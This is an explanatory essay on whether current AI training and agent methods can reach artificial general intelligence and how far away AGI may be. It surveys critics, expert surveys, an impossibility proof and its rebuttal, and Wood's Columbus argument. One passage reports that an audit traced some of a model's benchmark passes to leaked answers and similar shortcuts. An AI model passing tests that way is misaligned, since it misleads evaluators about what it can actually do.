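# Can current AI methods reach artificial general intelligence, and how far away is it if they cannot?

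## What current AI methods are and what general intelligence means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether anyone yet knows how to build it. The leading AI companies are trying to do so with similar methods. They train a very large neural network to predict text and other data, train it further with human feedback and by trial and error, and then let it reason at length and operate software. Many researchers doubt that these methods can produce AGI, however far they are scaled up, and some conclude that AGI must therefore be far away. Judging either claim requires being specific about what the methods include and what would count as AGI, because both have changed within a few years.

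### How a frontier model is made

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The largest networks have hundreds of billions or more. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the network's outputs. The first and broadest stage of training a large language model (LLM) is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and its parameters change slightly according to how wrong the prediction was.

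Most developers publish only an outline of how they train their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents every stage for six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and scores below the best commercial systems on most tests, so the report is more useful for understanding the training process than for judging what the most advanced models can do. Its pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. That stage used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. A shorter stage on better-chosen data then extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

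Commercial developers disclose the size of their training data in ranges. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts and captions. OpenAI generated some of the text with earlier GPT models, and the K2 team produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens of its own.

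A network that has only learned to predict text may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Developers correct this with human feedback. People compare answers and pick the better one, and developers use these choices as the basis for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards answers that earn more reward. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a short history of the field, credits OpenAI's InstructGPT with using this training to make models follow instructions, and ChatGPT with bringing it to general users in November 2022. Anthropic still uses crowd workers for preference selection, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model.

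Reinforcement learning can go further on tasks with checkable answers, because a program can replace the human judge. In the K2 work, the model operates in a software sandbox, uses a search engine or talks with a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and training reinforces the actions that led to success. The team trained five specialist copies this way, merged them into one model, and finally trained it to imitate worked demonstrations, mostly from two other developers' models.

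The team then measured what these last stages had added, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a live computer terminal. The model passed 37.8% of attempts beforehand, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2% after the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning had included no tasks related to this test, so the first gain is transfer from other tasks. Part of the second, larger gain came from better habits rather than new abilities. Before the demonstrations, the model kept interrupting programs that were merely slow, and it often sent commands in a format that the test software rejected. Afterwards it waited and got the format right. An audit traced 24 of the final model's 500 passes to leaked answers and similar shortcuts, and excluding them would lower its score to 66.9%.

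Reinforcement learning made the K2 specialist in office work much more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, and taught it a little that was new. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, while the share of tasks it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%.

### How it runs

Once training ends, a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Its performance still depends heavily on what happens at run time.

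In extended reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before it answers. With o1, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents* dates to December 2024, OpenAI showed that training a model to reason this way and letting it reason for longer raised its scores in mathematics and coding. A user can now get a better answer by using more computation, without needing a larger network.

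Tools let a model run code, search the web or operate a computer, and they can improve its performance more than upgrading to a newer model does. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on specialised charts, it scored 42.6% unaided and 86.2% when it could run code and crop the image. The previous model, Fable 5, scored 36.6% unaided and 84.2% with the same tools.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and reacts to what it finds. Teams of agents mainly save time. Anthropic had Fable 5.1 rebuild computer programs from their finished versions. A team of five copies reached a middling score about twice as fast as one copy, at a higher cost. A lead agent that could create helpers at will was slower than the fixed team at first but ended with the highest score. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model's November 2026 successor, describes the new model coordinating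 hundreds of helpers, or even more than a thousand.

A harness is the software that connects a model to its task, tools and notes, and it can substantially affect test results. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar games where it must explore, work out how things behave, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, reported a score of 99.9%, using a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, which had used the standard harness.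 The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large jump. Claims about what a model can or cannot do should therefore specify how it was run.

### Why "current methods" is a moving label

Several of these ingredients are recent. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay by Scott Alexander, roughly dates the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, to 2017, human feedback and chatbots to 2022, and extended reasoning to 2024. Reasoning training was a new idea in 2024, but by late 2026 it is standard, and people include it without comment when they speak of current methods.

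So the claim that current methods cannot reach AGI has changed in meaning. In 2022 it referred to networks trained to predict text, with human feedback at most, that usually answered immediately. In 2026 it refers to systems that have also practised on huge numbers of checkable tasks, reason for as long as the budget allows, use tools and work in teams. Evidence against the earlier claim does not necessarily count against the later one, and a critic who was right about the earlier claim still has to argue for the later one.

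It is also hard to say who won the older argument. Critics can point out that prediction alone was not enough, while defenders can reply that the additions fitted onto the same networks and took only a couple of years. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a 2025 talk, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called it misguided to ask whether scaling, meaning more computing power, data or model size with the same basic method, will be enough. Since GPT-1 in 2018, researchers have not only enlarged their models but also kept changing the architecture and the data, then added reasoning and agents. Toner describes all of this as continuing along one branch of a tree of possible technologies, and suggests asking instead whether that branch goes far enough or whether the field will have to back up and take another.

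People can draw the line around "current methods" in different places. In Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre listed fifteen human capabilities that the AI systems of mid-2024 lacked or had only weakly. He guessed how likely each was to reach human level by scaling, by adding techniques that researchers already knew, or by inventing new ones. For planning, his guesses were 10%, 85% and 5%. For learning and memory they were 5%, 80% and 15%. He reasoned that techniques for continual learning (lasting learning after deployment) existed but had not yet been built into large models. Known techniques had the largest share for eleven of the fifteen capabilities, and new ones led only for sentience. These are one person's guesses about systems now long out of date. But two people could agree with all of them and still disagree about whether current methods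 suffice, because one counts a known but unused technique as current and the other does not. For a forecast, that label matters less than when the technique will be ready. It has already been invented, but researchers still have to make it work at scale.

### What would count as general intelligence

General intelligence is no better defined than current AI methods. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an IBM explainer, describes AGI as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and adds that academics have not agreed on what would qualify. Others define it as the ability to do a large share of economically useful work. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that this redefines in economic terms what began as a cognitive idea, and that definitions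 based on benchmark scores lose the generality that was the original point. The ARC tests reflect a third view, that intelligence is skill at learning unfamiliar things. Some would also include physical competence, which Aguirre lists as embodied intelligence.

The same system can meet one of these standards and fail another. The scores below are for Claude Fable 5.2. The ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*, and the rest come from Anthropic.

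| What AGI would have to do | A test that bears on it | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any cognitive task | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in dozens of subjects), with tools | 74.2% |
| Most paid knowledge work | Remote Labor Index | 41.3% |
| Learn unfamiliar things | ARC-AGI-3 | 97.7% |
| Physical tasks as well | RoboDojo Sim (simulated robotics) | 64.9% |

Fable 5.2 qualifies as AGI if AGI means skill at learning and ARC-AGI-3 measures that skill, but not if AGI means doing most paid knowledge work. Neither conclusion is very secure, because no test is equivalent to the definition it is paired with. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard even for specialists, so a score of 74.2% is probably beyond any individual human, but it reveals little about whether a model can run a project or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing. The robotics score comes from a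 simulation. After GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC Prize's own test, the organization said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported. Scores also change quickly. The previous model, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index and 27.6% on the robotics test.

Some people think the argument is already over, for opposite reasons. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), holds that AGI is here. He takes "general" to be the key word, and considers language models general because, unlike every earlier landmark system, they turned out to be good for far more than they were trained to do. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, rejects the concept altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al.,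 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, asks whether humans themselves are truly general and argues that AI should embrace specialisation. When LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*).

In July 2026 LeCun and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson considered whether AI had already passed AGI. The answer depends on the definition. AI met Sloan's standard a while ago. It does not meet the standard of matching capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, at least while the best models score well under half on a test of remote work. This second standard leaves out physical skill, and "nearly all" means that one odd weakness does not disqualify a system. It is demanding, but it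 seems close to what most people have in mind when they argue about when AGI will arrive.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

The sufficiency question is whether current methods, scaled and refined, can reach AGI. The distance question is how long it will be until AGI arrives by any method. People often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second, arguing that AGI is a long way off because LLMs will never be AGI. Astral Codex Ten disputes this inference, as the futurist David Wood did in 2018. Wood's argument, which may be called the Columbus argument, is that doubts about today's methods do not show that new capabilities are far away.

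Whether current methods can reach artificial general intelligence does not determine how far away it is. Current methods might fall short, but the missing idea might be found next year, perhaps by a research group already working on it. Or current methods might suffice in principle but still take decades because the computing power they need is too expensive. Someone who is certain that LLMs are a dead end has ruled out one route and still has to estimate how long the others would take.

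A forecaster who doubts current methods therefore has to name a specific limit, so that some result could count against the doubt, and then test it against what systems of late 2026 can do. If the doubt survives, the forecaster needs to estimate how long researchers would take to find the missing idea and, separately, how long developers would need to turn it into a working system. The forecast then combines those delays with the chance that the doubt was wrong.

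## What the critics claim, from "not by scaling alone" to "never"

People who say that current methods will not reach AGI can mean very different things. Demis Hassabis thinks one or two breakthroughs may still be missing. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues argue that no form of machine learning could produce a human-like mind in a realistic amount of time. Both would count as doubters in a poll, but only van Rooij's view, if correct, implies that AGI is far away.

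The critics' doubts range roughly from mild to strong. The mildest is that text alone is not enough to learn from. Stronger doubts are that LLMs are not enough whatever data they learn from, that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) is not enough, and that no feasible machine learning is enough. Accepting one of these doubts means accepting the milder ones too, because if deep learning cannot reach AGI then LLMs cannot either. A stronger doubt also leaves fewer alternatives. Critics who doubt only LLMs can look to other kinds of neural network, which laboratories already know how to train, while those who doubt all machine learning have to look to approaches that have so far achieved much less.

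### Who doubts what

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. This objection applies much less to current methods, because developers now also use images, audio and video, and let models practise on software that responds to their actions. Someone could therefore fully accept the argument and still expect current methods to reach AGI.

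Yann LeCun makes the broader claim that LLMs are the wrong kind of system. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he regards them as a dead end and had left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul in October, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026). He said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a fully self-driving car, or a robot that can do a job without being trained for it. He accepts that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but thinks that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. LeCun helped invent the convolutional network, a standard neural network design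 for image recognition, and his alternative to LLMs is still machine learning. He objects only to what LLMs learn to predict.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, belongs near LeCun on the scale. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that exploit more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge, and supporters of scaling often cite it. But in 2025 Sutton said that LLMs learn to imitate people, and that an intelligent system should instead learn from the results of its own actions.

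Four other doubters are closer to the companies they criticise, and none of them rejects large neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the current approach would keep improving but fall short, mainly because models generalise much worse than people do. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, named continual learning and reliable computer use among the unsolved problems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasises continual learning most. Hassabis also expects to need new ideas, but he wants to push scaling as far as possible and thinks it will be at least a key part of AGI.

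Gary Marcus goes further and doubts that deep learning is enough. He wrote in 2022 that it was hitting a wall, and he wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit rules and facts. His doubt has become harder to test, because a model that writes and runs code already combines the two. For example, using code more than doubled Claude Fable 5.1's score on specialised charts. Marcus could have counted that as support for hybrids, while Anthropic could have counted it as an improvement to its LLM.

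Other people, at the opposite end from van Rooij, think that current methods suffice or nearly do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI" could be as little as one or two years away but might take much longer. He means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is a higher bar than AGI.

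Many of these people have a financial or career stake in the answer. Altman and Amodei sell LLMs, while LeCun and Sutskever have raised money by promising something better. Their support for a view is therefore weak evidence for it, and asking what kind of limit each critic has in mind is more useful.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) distinguishes five claims about human-level language: that no computer could produce it, that producing it would take too much computation, that language models could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, that they lack the capacity to represent it, and that it is not a computational process at all. He found that surprisingly many arguments are about learning from data, even when they seem to make a stronger claim.

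LeCun's argument concerns whether training on text would give a neural network a world model. A large enough network could in principle contain one, because it can represent almost any function. Guerzhoy reads the complaint by the philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl, that such systems cannot reason about interventions, the same way. The "stochastic parrot" objection, as Guerzhoy interprets it, is about capacity. It compares LLMs to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding ones. For any fixed n, an n-gram model lacks the capacity to add two arbitrary whole numbers. But the comparison becomes less apt as neural networks get larger and train for longer.

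This matters for forecasting because limits on learning can change. Researchers can alter the data, the training task or the network, and then measure whether the problem has shrunk. None of those changes would remove a limit on what any computer could do. Guerzhoy also found that even the arguments he could state formally were far from provable, usually because cognitive science is not developed enough or because one can infer little about typical cases from a result about the hardest possible ones.

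### What researchers said when asked

The most quoted evidence that experts doubt current methods is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 in its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). Of those asked, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students.

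The question covered all current AI approaches, but press coverage sometimes narrowed it to language models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, does this, although the article itself refers to existing AI systems. The difference affects where the respondents belong on the scale, because doubting every current approach is a stronger claim than doubting only LLMs.

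On the other hand, the words "scaling up" make the claim weaker. Researchers could answer "very unlikely" whether they thought AGI needed one modest addition to an LLM or thought it was impossible. Other answers suggest that many respondents had a substantial addition in mind. When AAAI asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic techniques, 61.8% said at least half, which is closer to Marcus's view than to Hassabis's.

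The 76% may also represent many fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). Most of the sample were academics, who have less commercial reason to promote LLMs but, according to the report, also do not build the leading models.

The survey's date is a bigger problem. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when training models to reason at length was only months old, so the 76% figure measures opinion about an earlier generation of systems.

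AAAI also did not ask when AGI would arrive, so anyone who cites the survey as evidence that AGI is far off is adding their own inference. The panel's chapter on embodied AI gives reason to doubt that inference. According to the chapter, nobody could yet build an embodied agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks, and there seemed to be no intrinsic obstacle so far.

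### The dates that doubters give

Some prominent critics have given dates, and they are closer than a reader might guess from the criticism.

| Critic | When he said it | What he was dating | His estimate | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee | About a decade | Around 2035 |
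| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | AGI, including human-like learning on the job | A decade or two | 2035 to 2045 |

These three estimates are not independent, since Sutskever and Karpathy both gave theirs on Patel's podcast and all three men follow the same research. The estimates are also about a year old, and any of the men may have changed his mind since. Still, each says that something important is missing, and each expects AGI within about twenty years. Hassabis, who also thinks that breakthroughs may be needed, has spoken of AGI by around 2030. Many of the best-known critics therefore do not conclude that AGI is generations away just because LLMs are not enough.

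Sutskever's range covers both an urgent problem and a fairly distant one. His diagnosis of today's models does not show where in that range AGI falls, because the timing depends on how quickly research tends to produce new ideas. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this is typical of the debate. They say people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society disagree mostly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. They identify three points of dispute: whether intelligence can exist without biology, what time frame a prediction should cover, and what course technology follows over the long run.

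Some optimists are sure of the outcome without knowing how it will come about. According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, but said that nobody could yet predict the process that would produce it and that the process was not important.

### The argument that no machine learning can do it

If someone proved that no feasible method of machine learning could produce a human-like mind, forecasters would no longer need to consider which new idea might arrive next. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have such a proof. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that systems that seem human-like are "decoys".

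They begin with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and make her job as easy as they can. She may use any machine-learning method, present or future, at no cost. Her data has no errors or bias, and she can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a human might show in it. They also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human must exist, and Ingenia only has to find one.

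The standard for success is also very low. Each situation is a string of *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of pure guessing. If a human might do any of two things out of ten possible ones, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The term ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia only has to produce such a program with a probability that meets the same condition.

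van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a known hard problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a supply of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of digits and *y* is a single digit, and knows in advance that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. In other words, no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, provided that some standard but unproven assumptions in computer science hold.

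The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method, *M*, can do Ingenia's job.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its pairs to *M*, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human behaviour in it.
3. Run *M* many times, test each program it produces on fresh pairs, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, *M* will very probably have found one that beats guessing. If no program can beat guessing, the best one will not beat it either.
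5. The best program's score therefore shows which case is true, so *M* has quickly solved a problem that has no quick solution. No such *M* can exist.

van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from this. They accept that learning may work in trivially simple situations, but hold that the resources it needs become astronomical as situations approach human complexity. They apply the result to whole capacities such as language, reasoning and perception as well as to complete minds. Building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole. If today's systems seem human-like, they argue, that is because people have not tested them rigorously enough.

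### What is wrong with the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the flaw in the distribution *D*. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task with *D* describing what humans do, but their proof allows *D* to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The second step above depends on this change. The pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with human behaviour, so a method that learns only from human behaviour may fail on them, and then no contradiction follows.

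Human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and the images people respond to have regularities that random pixels lack. A learning method can exploit that structure without being able to learn everything. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have accepted that since the 1980s, and it does not show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that no fast method can learn.

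Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics does not change, so the same proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. The proof would also apply to learning whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, which is trivial.

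He then considers how someone might repair the proof, and sees three obstacles. First, a theorem about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Second, it is hard to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow complicated procedures, perhaps including ones that scramble information irreversibly, but they usually need pen and paper, and learning becomes easier if the training data include their written steps. The data may even contain computer code for the procedure. Hiding the steps can make the task impossible, just as nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that would not be an interesting limit on AI. Third, every learning method has built-in tendencies that suit some problems better than others. Convolutional networks suit images, and a proof would have to rule out that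 some method suits human behaviour equally well.

Guerzhoy's reply seems to refute the proof, but it does not show that AGI is feasible, as he says himself. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

A language model that continues a sentence plausibly does far better than choosing words at random, and plausible continuations are a form of human behaviour. This counts against their claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even their low standard for success. They could reply that such situations are still too simple to show the problem. But then the theorem does not indicate how complex a situation has to be before learning breaks down, so it cannot support a forecast about the next few decades. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, makes the general point that results in complexity theory mostly describe how fully general solutions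 behave as problems grow without limit, and so have little practical bearing on what AI or humans can do.

The existence of humans is also evidence against strict impossibility. Guerzhoy points out in a later paper that a physical process on Earth did produce creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event occurred or the standard assumptions about which problems are hard are wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that the problem is hopeless, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI might arrive, because evolution took billions of years and operated across the whole planet.

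### Arguments from mathematics and insight

An even stronger claim is that no ordinary computer can reproduce human thought, however it is programmed. The physicist Roger Penrose argued for this using Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose thinks human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" (quoted in the essay *Paradigms for computation*).

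Even if that is correct, it does not rule out LLMs, because an LLM is not a knowably sound procedure either. It guesses, makes mistakes and corrects some of them, as mathematicians do, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a fallible program from finding the same truths as a fallible human.

*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* makes a more modest version of this argument, that settling open mathematical questions is inherently difficult to automate. This is surely true in general, since no efficient method is known that finds a proof whenever a reasonably short one exists. Yet in 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. The general difficulty applies to human mathematicians too, and it has not stopped them or AI systems from solving particular problems that matter.

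The data scientist Herbert Roitblat makes a different objection in his 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*. He thinks computers are good at problems where someone has already specified the possible moves and what counts as a solution, so the machine only has to search for a path. Other problems require an insight, a new way of representing the problem. A general intelligence would have to find such representations itself, but Roitblat argues that present computational methods leave this to human designers.

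This was a fair description of most AI in 2020, and it can be tested. Claude Fable 5.2's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that current systems can form their own representation of a new problem. The score is less conclusive about problems outside games. A game has a fixed set of moves and a definite end, while a client may not know what they want, and the same model scored well under half on the Remote Labor Index. Some of those failures may come from framing the problem poorly and others from ordinary mistakes in execution, but the overall score does not separate the two. Roitblat's objection therefore now holds only as a narrower doubt about messy, open-ended work.

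## Why a missing idea need not be far away: the Columbus argument

If one of the critics' doubts is right, AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Many people conclude from this that AGI is far away. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) saw "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years, citing as one reason that around three quarters of AI experts do not think scaling up LLMs will lead to it. That figure apparently comes from the AAAI survey, which had no question about when AGI would arrive.

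David Wood (2018) had objected to this kind of reasoning seven years earlier, in *Christopher Columbus and the surprising future of AI*. Critics were then saying that AGI was many decades away, perhaps centuries, and that nobody needed to worry about it yet. Wood compared them to the people who advised European rulers not to pay for Columbus's voyage.

### Columbus and his critics

Columbus wanted to reach Asia by sailing west. He estimated the distance from the Canary Islands to Japan at about 3,700 km. Scholars at the courts he approached correctly thought it was closer to 20,000 km, which made the plan hopeless. Eratosthenes had already worked out the size of the Earth in the third century BC. According to Wood, Columbus had confused two ancient units of distance, believed that Eurasia stretched much further around the globe than it does, and relied on a speculative 1474 map that showed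 a mythical island.

The Spanish king and queen eventually took the risk, partly because their Portuguese rivals had just found a way around Africa. Five weeks after leaving the Canaries, the crews sighted land in what is now the Bahamas. The critics had been right that Japan was farther away than Columbus thought, but neither he nor they knew that a continent lay in between.

Wood accepts that critics of AI may have good reason to place AGI many decades away, and thinks they are "very likely correct" that present mechanisms will not get there. He denies only that "meaningful new continents of AI capability" must therefore be as distant as Japan was. To know that, a critic would need to know what other kinds of artificial mind are possible, and nobody does. Researchers might stumble on what Wood calls Artificial Unexpected Intelligence (AUI), which would not be AGI but would still change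 history.

The story supports this conclusion about AUI better than any conclusion about AGI. After Columbus found America, Japan was still about 20,000 km west of the Canaries, and no expedition reached Asia by sailing west until 1521. If AGI corresponds to Japan, it could still be far away even if important discoveries come soon.

A forecaster who wants to apply the argument to AGI itself therefore needs another premise, and Wood argues for two. The first is that nobody has measured the distance to AGI, whereas Columbus's critics had Eratosthenes's estimate of the Earth's circumference. The second is that an unexpected discovery would speed up the remaining progress toward AGI.

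### How AI research differs from an Atlantic crossing

Wood himself names three differences between the two cases. There was one Columbus, but in 2018 scores of projects, perhaps hundreds, were trying to devise new kinds of AI, and many were well funded. More projects mean a better chance that one finds something.

How much better depends on where they go, and success on one route can draw explorers away from the others. Portugal lost interest in Columbus's plan after Bartolomeu Dias rounded the southern tip of Africa in 1488, because it now had its own sea route to the east. AI companies have a similar incentive. Astral Codex Ten argues that leading laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while scaling LLMs still produces results, and that if scaling stalls they will quickly try the alternatives they already have. On that view, there are fewer serious searches for a new paradigm than the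 number of projects suggests, but there could be more within months.

The second difference is that sailors could describe their progress west by longitude alone, whereas possible minds differ in many ways at once. Wood takes this as another reason to keep an open mind. It is a reason to distrust short estimates as much as long ones, because if we cannot measure the distance to artificial general intelligence, it may be further away than we expect.

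The third difference is that an AUI could help with the research that comes after it. This matters most for AGI, because an unexpected discovery would then speed up the remaining work. Wood imagined AGI following within months of such a discovery, or even days or hours. AI already gives some of this help. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code.

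But writing code is only part of AI research. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, spot the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures. He thought AI systems had not yet demonstrated those abilities. If he is right, and if the missing idea takes rare creativity, AI may speed up the rest of the research much more than the discovery itself.

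### Seven missing abilities

Wood returned to the argument in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, a chapter written after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. There he gives a reason to think that nobody can measure the distance to AGI, in the form of a thought experiment. Suppose everyone agreed that AI lacked seven abilities that human intelligence has. His examples of missing abilities include learning a concept from a few examples, using common sense to resolve ambiguity, and telling whether one thing causes another. Suppose also that some researchers have a credible idea for supplying one of the seven. Their project could end in three ways:

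1. It makes a small advance, but the ability is still missing and turns out to be harder to create than they expected.
2. It delivers the ability and several of the others too, because the seven were less independent than people had thought.
3. It delivers that one ability, and six remain.

Nobody knows beforehand which it will be. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that every project takes two years.

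| How the research goes | Years until AI has all seven abilities |
|---|---|
| Seven projects at once, all successful | 2 |
| One project at a time; the first delivers four abilities and the second delivers three | 4 |
| One project at a time, each delivering one ability | 14 |
| One project at a time, each delivering one ability or, half the time, nothing | 28 on average |

The list of missing abilities and the length of a project are the same in every row, yet the wait varies from 2 years to 28. The arrival date of AGI therefore cannot be predicted by counting what AI cannot do. Transpolitica warns forecasters on this basis not to insist that AGI cannot arrive before some year, such as 2030, or that it must have arrived by some later one, such as 2065. Wood was arguing for urgency and emphasised the first warning, but the second follows just as well, because researchers could fail at the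 same ability again and again. He compares this to driving steadily along a road that leads into an unknown kind of swamp, where the vehicle could be stuck indefinitely.

LLMs have shown that abilities can arrive together or separately. Training on text taught the same networks to translate, summarise and write code, which researchers had once pursued as separate problems. Reasoning training, by contrast, mostly improved performance on work that a computer can check, and most work can't be checked this way. Ord says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that an AI learning to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He lists assuming that capabilities arrive together as a common mistake in forecasting AGI, but it would also be a mistake to assume that each one needs its own breakthrough.

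### The route and the waiting time

The claim that AGI needs a new idea is about how to reach AGI and does not imply how long it will take. Two people can accept it while one expects AGI in five years and the other in fifty.

The wait for AGI may depend on how different its methods must be from current ones, which Astral Codex Ten presents as the key question. The essay compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree, on which the question is how recent an ancestor AGI and LLMs would share. The claim that AGI needs a new idea covers two cases. If Yann LeCun is right, AGI may still use deep learning, and much of what laboratories know about training large networks would carry over. If the missing idea replaces deep learning as well, less would carry over.

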